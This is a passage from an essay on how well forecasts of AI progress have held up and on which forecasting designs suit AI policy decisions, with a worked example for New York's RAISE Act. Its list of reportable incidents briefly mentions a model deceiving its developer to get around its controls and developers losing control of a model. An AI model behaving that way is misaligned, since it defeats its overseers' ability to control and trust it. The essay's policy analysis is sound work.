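The programming result is less solid than it looks. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a reader pointed out that the hard section had only 15 problems, so each is worth nearly 7 points. Before the jump to 33%, the four best models had solved one problem each, and together they had solved three different ones. The question also resolves to the highest score any model achieves, which can only rise, and luck will push it up when many models try a short test.

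The table also exaggerates how one-sided the errors are, because its long-range forecasts can be proved too low before their deadlines but not too high. Once AI scores 94% on FrontierMath, a forecast of 75% by 2030 was too low. The median expert also expected AI to use 7% of US electricity by 2030, up from about 1%, and nobody knows yet whether that is too high. These forecasts can't be scored fairly until their deadlines pass. The 2022 tournament's benchmark questions don't have this problem, because the institute scored them at dates it had fixed in advance.

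In April and May 2026 the institute repeated a question from the first survey, on how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies. The scale, devised by Nate Silver, puts credit cards at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at 8 ("technology of the century") and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times, so the results can't be explained by a change in who answered. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Over the nine months between surveys, the superforecasters' most common first choice changed from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century".

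The revisions were modest. Three-quarters of the participants changed their forecasts by less than a point, and 11% lowered them by more than a point. The survey also ended months before the results in mathematics. The median expert thought there was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and expected that to happen around 2050 if it did. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

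The panel's forecasts of task length suggest that many experts expected progress to slow. AI could complete tasks of 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecast for December 2026 was 3.4 hours, which means doubling about every seven months. But the median expert expected AI to reach eight hours only by 2030, which would mean doubling once every two and a half to three years after December 2026. These medians come from separate questions, so few individuals may have held both views. Some experts may also have doubted that anyone could measure such long tasks.

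A survey that closed on 10 June 2026 shows how much can depend on the rules for resolving a question. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The event didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Someone who had forecast heavier government intervention was right in substance but hasn't received credit for it yet.

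### Forecasts that were about right or too high

Not every crowd was too cautious. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast the state of AI at the end of that year, and 421 people answered. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the results with the organisers.

| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
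| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, where 1 is a human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
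| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters greatly overestimated public concern and somewhat overestimated SWE-Bench scores, but they underestimated revenue by almost half. The organisers had given them an outdated baseline of $4.7 billion, which used a figure for OpenAI from the previous August. But Epoch AI estimates that even with the correct baseline of $6.4 billion, the assumed growth of two to three times a year would have given at most about $19 billion, whereas revenue grew 4.8 times.

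They also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its danger ratings for its models. They gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for helping to create chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The forecasts have a Brier score of about 0.26, no better than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving 50% each time. Epoch AI thinks people had underrated how much language models would help novices with biological weapons.

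The match on FrontierMath was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, up from a previous record of 2%. Forecasts made before the announcement were about 30% too low, and those made afterwards were about 10% too high.

A scenario called *AI 2027*, published in 2025, went too far in the other direction. It describes AI taking over AI research and reaching superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of its pace, and later raised this to about 75%. Their grade depends on how they combine the measures. In February, averaging individual predictions instead of groups of predictions also gave 75%. The scenario was still too low on revenue. Todd notes that it had its leading company earning $38 billion a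 year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

### Why most forecasts were too slow

Forecasters who start from past rates of change will underestimate progress when it speeds up. Todd writes that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and that many of the forecasts in Todd's article were halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also treated growth as adding the same amount each year, when it was closer to doubling. If a score starts at 2% and reaches 4% after one year, it will reach 10% after four years if it keeps gaining two points a year, but 32% if it keeps doubling.

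But past rates explain only part of the error. In the 2022 tournament, extending the trend was at least as accurate as the crowd, and the experts' forecasts of task length fall well below the trend after 2026. Many people apparently expected progress to slow for reasons other than past rates. In the AI Digest survey, some of those who guessed too low on Cybench hadn't extended the trend. There was also no past rate for an event such as AI proving a famous conjecture, so forecasters had to judge whether doing well on hard problems with known answers would carry over to unsolved ones. Todd expected it to carry over less than it did.

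The choice of participants also matters, though less than one might expect. Superforecasters had earned their title on geopolitical questions, where things often stay the same. AI Digest's respondents were mostly AI enthusiasts, and half expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their benchmark forecasts were more accurate than the LEAP panel's have been so far, but the respondents were forecasting only a year ahead. Those who expected such machines by 2030 were no more accurate than the rest (p = 0.39), which is evidence against the idea that belief in fast progress made the forecasts good.

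Weak incentives are a poor explanation for why the forecasts were too low. Nobody will soon collect a prize for a good forecast about 2040, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, or about eight minutes a question. But carelessness should make forecasts noisier, not consistently too low, unless hurried people stay close to the past figures they see on the screen. The panel's forecasts were also too low on questions that resolve within a year or so, and superforecasters, who spent twice as long on each survey, did no better.

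Prediction markets would be a natural check on this, because traders on Polymarket or Kalshi lose money if they are too slow. But published scores for those exchanges usually group AI with other topics in a broad category such as technology. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends running regular tournaments on AI milestones six months to two years away and tracking how well researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets do.

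Some forecasting errors come from the benchmarks themselves. Scores often rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they near the maximum, so a forecaster who sees only the slow start will guess too low. Forecasts can also be too high near the top. Some people expected SWE-Bench scores to reach the ceiling of about 90%, but they stopped at 81%. Once a benchmark is nearly solved, as FrontierMath is, its scores can no longer be used to distinguish people who expected steady progress from people who expected an explosion.

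Forecasts of AI's effects outside the laboratory have been wrong in both directions. Revenue exceeded nearly everyone's expectations, and AI assisted 5.7% of work by the end of 2025, while most of the panel had expected about 4%. Public concern grew much less than AI Digest's readers had predicted. According to Todd, most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not have a large effect on GDP or employment by now. Someone who raises their benchmark forecasts because of this record would need separate evidence to raise a forecast of job losses by the same amount.

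## Which designs suit decisions on AI policy?

People who write rules for AI have to act before they know how fast it will improve or what harm it will do. Forecasts should help them, even though most past ones underestimated how fast AI would improve. The American and British governments and some AI companies have tried crowd forecasting, but there is very little public evidence that it changed a decision.

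### Who has used crowd forecasts

RAND, an American policy research organisation, ran a public platform that put questions about technology and world politics to several thousand people. The platform began as Foretell at Georgetown University, became INFER at the University of Maryland, and moved to RAND in 2024. According to RAND, people made 200,901 forecasts on 409 questions before the program ended.

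*RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2024) describes some uses of crowd forecasts. One research team asked the crowd about China's ability to make advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on computer chips. The team compared the answers with those of RAND's own analysts, and one member expected the results to "help inform proposed policy actions". A US government client asked for forecasts on trouble spots around the world and on China's AI technology. The overview doesn't name a decision that the forecasts changed.

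The British government's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment ran a forecasting program called Cosmic Bazaar. The program shared a set of questions, some of them on AI, with INFER, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *INFER x Cosmic Bazaar Collaboration*. A former Treasury official who now heads the Swift Centre, a British forecasting organisation, writes in *Why forecasting fails decision makers* that the UK has closed its internal forecasting market.

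AI companies publish safety frameworks, or scaling policies, which set out the safeguards they will add as their models become more capable. In *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop*, the chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute writes that its work has informed these policies, mostly on biological weapons and cyberattacks, but that the details are confidential. A public example of the institute's influence comes from its 2022 tournament, in which participants predicted that AI would soon reach the top scores on most existing benchmarks. The funder Coefficient Giving later offered grants for better benchmarks and told the institute that the tournament had played a part.

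The post was a reply to *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, by a former top-ranked trader on Manifold. The trader estimates that donors in the effective altruism movement have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, and can't point to a decision that forecasting demonstrably improved. Confidentiality may explain some of the lack of public examples, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the institute's claims. One reader replied that the companies would probably have written the same policies without the forecasts.

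The American intelligence agencies' classified prediction market shows that accurate forecasts can go unused. Samotin and colleagues report that the National Intelligence Council took over the market and then handed it back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that running a permanent system was outside their research mission, and funding ran out in 2020. Only 8% of the officials interviewed blamed tools that were hard to use or understand, so better software would probably not have saved the market.

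### Would a law lower the risk?

An official deciding whether to support a law needs a conditional forecast, the probability of some harm if the law passes and if it doesn't. A market can provide this with two contracts on a major AI incident, one that applies only if the law passes and another that applies only if it fails. The exchange cancels the contract whose condition isn't met and refunds the stakes. In 2000 Robin Hanson proposed futarchy, a system of government that would use markets to judge whether policies deliver what they promise.

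Suppose a contract on the risk if the law passes trades at 14 cents, and a contract on the risk if it doesn't pass trades at 26. These prices could arise even if the law did nothing, although it seems to cut the risk almost in half.

| | Cautious world | Reckless world |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that we live in it | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that the law passes | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of a major incident, with or without the law | 10% | 30% |

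Suppose the chance of an incident is 10% in a cautious world, where companies are careful and politicians cooperate, and 30% otherwise, whether or not a law passes. If the law passes, there is an 80% chance that we live in the cautious world, so the chance of an incident is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30%, or 14%. If it fails, the chance that we live in the cautious world is 20%, and the chance of an incident is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 30%, or 26%. Market prices of 14% and 26% would therefore both be right, even though the law has no effect on the risk.

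The bias can also make a useful law look harmful, because governments often act when they are already worried. Suppose reckless and cautious worlds are equally likely, and the law passes in 80% of reckless worlds and 20% of cautious ones. Suppose also that it cuts the chance of an incident from 30% to 20% in reckless worlds and from 10% to 6% in cautious ones. The forecast chance of an incident is then about 17% if the law passes and 14% if it doesn't, although the law helps in both kinds of world.

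One remedy is to ask forecasters about each kind of world separately. In the first example, they would give 10% for the cautious world and 30% for the reckless one, with or without the law. Alexander suggests that AI forecasters could do this for many factors at once. Ten yes/no factors make 1,024 combinations, which is too many for people to forecast but manageable for a program. At least one company does something similar, though nobody has studied how well it works. The method also leaves out any factor that nobody listed.

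AI systems may need to improve first. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute is now testing them on *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes, which they can't do with a real country.

A government could also use a decision market, promising to pass the law if and only if the market predicted a lower risk with it than without it. The law's passage would then depend only on prices that every trader could see, so it would tell traders nothing more about underlying conditions. This removes the bias only if lawmakers actually give up their discretion, and it would let anyone rich enough to move the price influence whether the law passes.

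Refunds also weaken conditional markets by reducing the expected reward for research. When a law has a 10% chance of passing, a trader who expects good research to earn 5 cents a contract if the law passes will earn half a cent on average, with money tied up in the meantime. Metaculus has tried conditional questions without money at stake, but a former head of technology there writes in Asterisk that potential users haven't adopted the forecasts.

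### Bets that take 14 years to pay

Many questions about AI policy concern the 2030s or later, and interest rates distort market prices over such long periods. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening by the end of 2040, 14 years from now, and savings earn 4% a year. A dollar in the bank would grow to about $1.73 (1.04^14) by then. A contract that pays $1 if the event happens is therefore worth 0.60/1.73 today, or about 35 cents. Anyone who read that price as a probability would underestimate the chance by about 25 percentage points.

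A trader who knows the true chance is 60% would buy "yes" only below 35 cents. This trader values a "no" contract at 0.40/1.73, or 23 cents, and so would bet against the event only if "yes" cost more than 77 cents. At any price between 35 and 77 cents, the trader does better by leaving the money in the bank, so the price can stay wrong for years.

Market prices are even less informative about rare disasters. If the true chance is 1%, an informed trader has no reason to buy or sell at any price from about 0.6 to 43 cents. A market could therefore price a catastrophe by 2040 at 20 cents even if its true chance were 1%.

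An exchange can remove this distortion by paying the market rate of interest on everything that traders have staked. Money then grows as fast in the contract as in the bank, and the trader in the example would buy below 60 cents and sell above it. But most people still prefer quick results. The analysis in Asterisk found that even on the useful questions at Kalshi and Polymarket, most trading was in markets that resolved within 90 days. More trading went with greater accuracy only in markets that lasted 90 days or longer, which suggests that money may help most in these longer markets, where traders are least willing to put it.

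A prediction poll doesn't tie up anyone's money, but few people will work hard now for a prize in 2040. Organisers can pay forecasters a fee for each update and score them on related questions that resolve sooner.

### Easy questions and useful ones

Commercial exchanges list the questions that people want to bet on. Sport accounts for roughly 90% of Kalshi's trading, and over 80% of Polymarket's is on sport, cryptocurrency prices or elections. The analysis in Asterisk found a few dozen AI markets, with $25 million traded, and concluded that they were too low in quality to guide decisions. For example, Kalshi's market on the week's best AI model depended on a website where users vote for the answers they prefer, so someone choosing an AI regulation would learn little from it.

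Listing better questions doesn't guarantee that people will trade on them. Kalshi opened in July 2021 with regular markets on COVID-19 cases and vaccinations, the sort of questions experts had asked for. They attracted an average of $8,000 each. A week before the Omicron variant arrived, one market gave a 3% chance that German cases would pass a certain level by late December, and they did. No hospital system or public health agency seems to have used the prices.

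A sponsor can pay for research by subsidising an automated market maker. With Hanson's formula and a *b* of 10,000, the sponsor could lose at most about $6,900 on a contract that pays $1 and starts at 50 cents. A trader who moved the price to 80 cents would earn about $4,700 if the contract paid out, which may be enough to persuade someone to spend a week researching an obscure regulation.

Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* argues that IARPA chose questions for its forecasting tournaments that were easy to write and resolve, at the expense of policy relevance. The Swift Centre's head thinks that forecasters spend weeks on exact definitions while senior officials are still trying to work out which risks they should be looking at. Careful definitions are still necessary for scoring forecasts, but a good score is of little use to an official if the question leaves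 out what they care about. The question on government restrictions had this problem when it missed the American order against Anthropic's models.

### When a forecast changes the outcome

A public forecast can cause people to act in ways that make it more or less likely to come true. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Price as Focal Point*, argues that this happens mainly through donors, journalists and officials, who respond to market prices far more than voters do. After Joe Biden debated poorly in June 2024, Polymarket's price for his withdrawal from the race rose from about 19% to 50% by the next day. Donors could judge the debate for themselves, but they could also see from the price that other people were taking his withdrawal seriously. Nechepurenko doesn't claim that the market caused the withdrawal, and one case couldn't prove it.

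Published warnings about AI could prevent the harms they predict. Suppose the chance of a serious AI-assisted cyberattack is 30% if nobody publishes a forecast, and every 10 points of published risk lead companies to add defenses that lower the chance by 5 points. A published forecast of 30% would be too high, because it would lower the chance to 15%. Forecasters trying to be accurate would instead publish 20%, since that forecast would lower the chance to 20%. Officials who took that figure as the risk without new defenses would underestimate the risk by a third.

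Money gives traders another reason to interfere with the records that settle their bets. *Prediction markets can work without money on the line* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) lists manipulated temperature readings and threats to journalists among the recent scandals around Kalshi and Polymarket. Temperature readings and news reports can both determine who gets paid. A scored poll with small prizes gives people much less reason to tamper with them.

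### Matching the design to the question

| Question | Example | Suitable design |
|---|---|---|
| Short-run and countable | How much will the largest AI companies earn next year? | A scored poll of proven forecasters and a few good bots, or a market if people already want to trade |
| Long-run | Will AI do most office work by 2040? | A panel that updates every few months and is scored on nearer questions |
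| Conditional | How much would a licensing law reduce losses from cyberattacks? | A small panel that gives estimates with and without the law, and its reasons |
| Catastrophic | Will AI help someone cause a pandemic by 2035? | Specialists and proven forecasters who estimate each step separately |

Markets fit the first row best, because traders get their money back soon and the result is hard to dispute. Even there, a secret or obscure question may have too few traders. Perry World House (2022), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, recommended that the US government build a platform that combines stated forecasts, rather than a market, and that each forecast come with an explanation of its context. The institute's chief executive points out that markets discourage people from sharing their reasons, since a trader profits from knowing what others don't.

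For the other three rows, the organiser needs people who will answer a question even if they might never receive a payout. Recognised specialists have an advantage because officials can cite them in a government report more easily than they can cite anonymous traders. Proven forecasters should answer alongside them, so officials can see where the two groups differ.

Forecasts of catastrophes are almost impossible to score. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 50 disasters a 1% chance and another gives each a 3% chance. If the disasters are independent and none happens, that result is only 2.8 times as likely under the first forecast as under the second (0.99^50 is 0.61 and 0.97^50 is 0.22). Prediction markets don't solve this problem, because few people would bet on a catastrophe that might stop them from collecting.

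Breaking the question into steps lets the organiser check parts of the forecast. To forecast the risk of a pandemic caused with the help of AI, a panel might estimate how many people will try to make a dangerous virus, how many of them AI would help to succeed, and how likely a release would be to spread. Laboratory studies can test the second step within a year or two by measuring how much AI helps novices with harmless versions of the same work. If the panel's estimate for that step turns out to be wrong by a factor of three, its overall estimate should change by about the same factor.

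### An example from New York

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require companies that train the largest AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to a new state office within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has happened. A forecast of how many reports will arrive in 2027 could help the office decide how many people to hire to review them.

The definition of an incident makes a low number likely. New York State Senate's *Definitions* covers four kinds:

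- Someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, and a person is killed or injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk comes true. The law defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and a person is killed or injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

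If a model broke into a hospital's computers and copied its records, this would probably not count unless someone was hurt or the model had deceived its developer. Most reports, if there are any, will probably be of the fourth kind.

The number of incident reports will also be hard to find out. According to New York State Senate's *Reporting*, they are exempt from public-records requests. From 1 January 2028, the office has to produce an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed, but this need not include a total. An incident reported in December 2027 might not appear until the second annual report. A workable question therefore has to be about the contents of the office's annual report.

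> How many critical safety incidents will the office have reviewed, according to New York's first annual report under section 1422 of the General Business Law? The possible answers are 0, 1–2, 3–9, and 10 or more.

The organisers would accept any official figure made public by 30 June 2028 and cancel the question if there was none. They would ask separately whether a figure will appear, and score that question either way. The two questions are connected because the office might announce that it had reviewed no incidents but withhold a figure of one or two, which could let people guess which company was involved. Forecasters would have to allow for this, as traders do in a conditional market.

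The organisers could recruit 25 people with strong records on earlier questions and 15 specialists, such as security engineers and lawyers who have handled other kinds of incident reports. They would exclude employees of AI developers and of the office, who might know the answer or be able to change it. A few good bots could forecast separately, and the organisers could compare the bots' forecasts with the human ones before deciding whether to combine them.

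The question would open in mid-January 2027, because California's first report on such incidents is due on 1 January, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. If that report gives a figure, forecasters can start from it. Forecasters have predicted an official count before, in Swift Centre's *UK Ransomware forecasts*, which covered how many ransomware attacks Britain's cyber security agency would record in its annual report.

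**Payment.** Each person would receive $100 a month for updating forecasts on this and 19 related questions, which comes to $48,000 for the year. They could also earn up to $300 each for accuracy, paid at a fixed rate per point of their average score. A fixed rate avoids the extreme forecasts that a single large prize would encourage. A market would be a poor choice because the law also lets members of the public report incidents, so someone who had bet on a high number could file false reports and hope the office counted them.

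**Aggregation.** Participants would forecast in two private rounds and read one another's reasons in between, as in the Delphi method. The organisers would average the participants' latest forecasts, leave out any older than two months, and give more weight to people with better records. They would not extremize the result at first, since everyone would be reading the same law and the same few news stories.

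**Scoring.** The ranked probability score suits answers that have a natural order. It adds up the probabilities from the lowest answer to the highest and, at each step, squares the gap between the running total and the correct total, which is 0 before the correct answer and 1 from that answer onward. Suppose the correct answer is 1–2 and two forecasters each gave it 20%, but one put the other 80% on zero and the other put it on ten or more. The ordinary Brier score treats them the same. The ranked score, averaged over the three steps, is 0.21 for the first and 0.43 for the second, who was further off. The organisers would score the forecasts in effect each week and average the results.

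Even if the forecast is accurate, the count could be misleading because it depends on how many incidents companies notice and report. Suppose there are 20 real incidents in 2027, and companies notice half of them and report 40% of those. The office receives four reports. In 2028 there are 12 incidents, but companies notice 80% and report 80% of those. The office receives about eight reports, nearly twice as many, although the number of incidents has fallen by 40%.

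Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* makes failing to report an incident a violation, which should push companies to report the clear cases. But companies have to judge for themselves whether a deception showed a "materially increased" risk, and those that monitor their models less will notice fewer deceptions. If a high forecast led to tougher rules, companies would have another reason to treat doubtful cases as not reportable.

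The organisers could reduce this problem by asking about things that companies control less, such as how many incidents independent researchers will document, or whether the state will penalise anyone for failing to report. If the forecast for documented incidents rose while the forecast for official reports stayed near zero, the office would have a reason to look for incidents that companies hadn't reported.

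### Should a forecast trigger a rule?

The usual argument for letting forecasts trigger rules automatically is that officials otherwise ignore the forecasts. The Swift Centre's head writes that if an adviser put a raw percentage in a paper for a British minister, senior officials would probably send it back as too technical. A legislature could instead decide in advance that every large developer must let outsiders test its safeguards if the forecast chance of a certain harm stays above a threshold for a month. Lawmakers would set the threshold before they knew which company it would affect.

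The threshold should depend on the measure's cost. A measure is worth taking if it costs less than the chance of harm multiplied by the size of the harm and the share of it that the measure would prevent. If tests cost $5 million and would prevent a fifth of a $1 billion loss, they are worthwhile when the chance is above 2.5%. If delaying a model's release costs $100 million and would prevent half the loss, the threshold is 20%. Since crowds have tended to underestimate AI, a cautious government might set both thresholds lower.

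An automatic rule can make every possible forecast wrong. Suppose the chance of an attack is 30% without the tests and 10% with them, and the rule requires tests when the forecast reaches 20%. If the forecast is 20% or higher, the tests take place and the chance falls to 10%. If the forecast is lower, there are no tests and the chance is 30%.

Asking for the chance of an attack if there are no tests solves this, because the answer is 30% either way. But whenever the forecast leads to tests, the condition isn't met and nobody can score the forecast. The government could keep some forecasts scorable by skipping the tests at random one time in ten, but few politicians would agree to that when the danger seemed real.

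Companies would also try to influence a forecast that could cost them money. A developer facing a $100 million delay could afford to lose several million dollars holding a market price below the threshold that would trigger the delay. A poll of selected people is harder to influence with money, although the company could still lobby over the panel's membership and the question's wording.

When a forecast is only advice, all of this matters less, and people can learn from how the forecasters reached it. The Swift Centre's head thinks forecasts are most useful when two people in a meeting discover that their estimates are 40 points apart and have to explain why. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, makes a similar point about planning exercises, which bring experts and decision-makers together to think through what could happen. Decision-makers would miss that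 conversation if they relied on an automatic rule or a number bought from an AI company. Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026), in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, recommend that intelligence agencies use forecasting to supplement their existing methods, not replace them.

Officials can ignore advice, as they did with the classified market. A forecast could instead trigger a duty to respond. In New York, for example, if the panel put the chance of ten or more incidents above 10%, the law could give the office 30 days to tell the legislature how it would review them. A false alarm would waste a few days' work, and companies would gain little by keeping the forecast low. An official would still have to decide on stronger measures, such as delaying a model's release, and answer for the decision.
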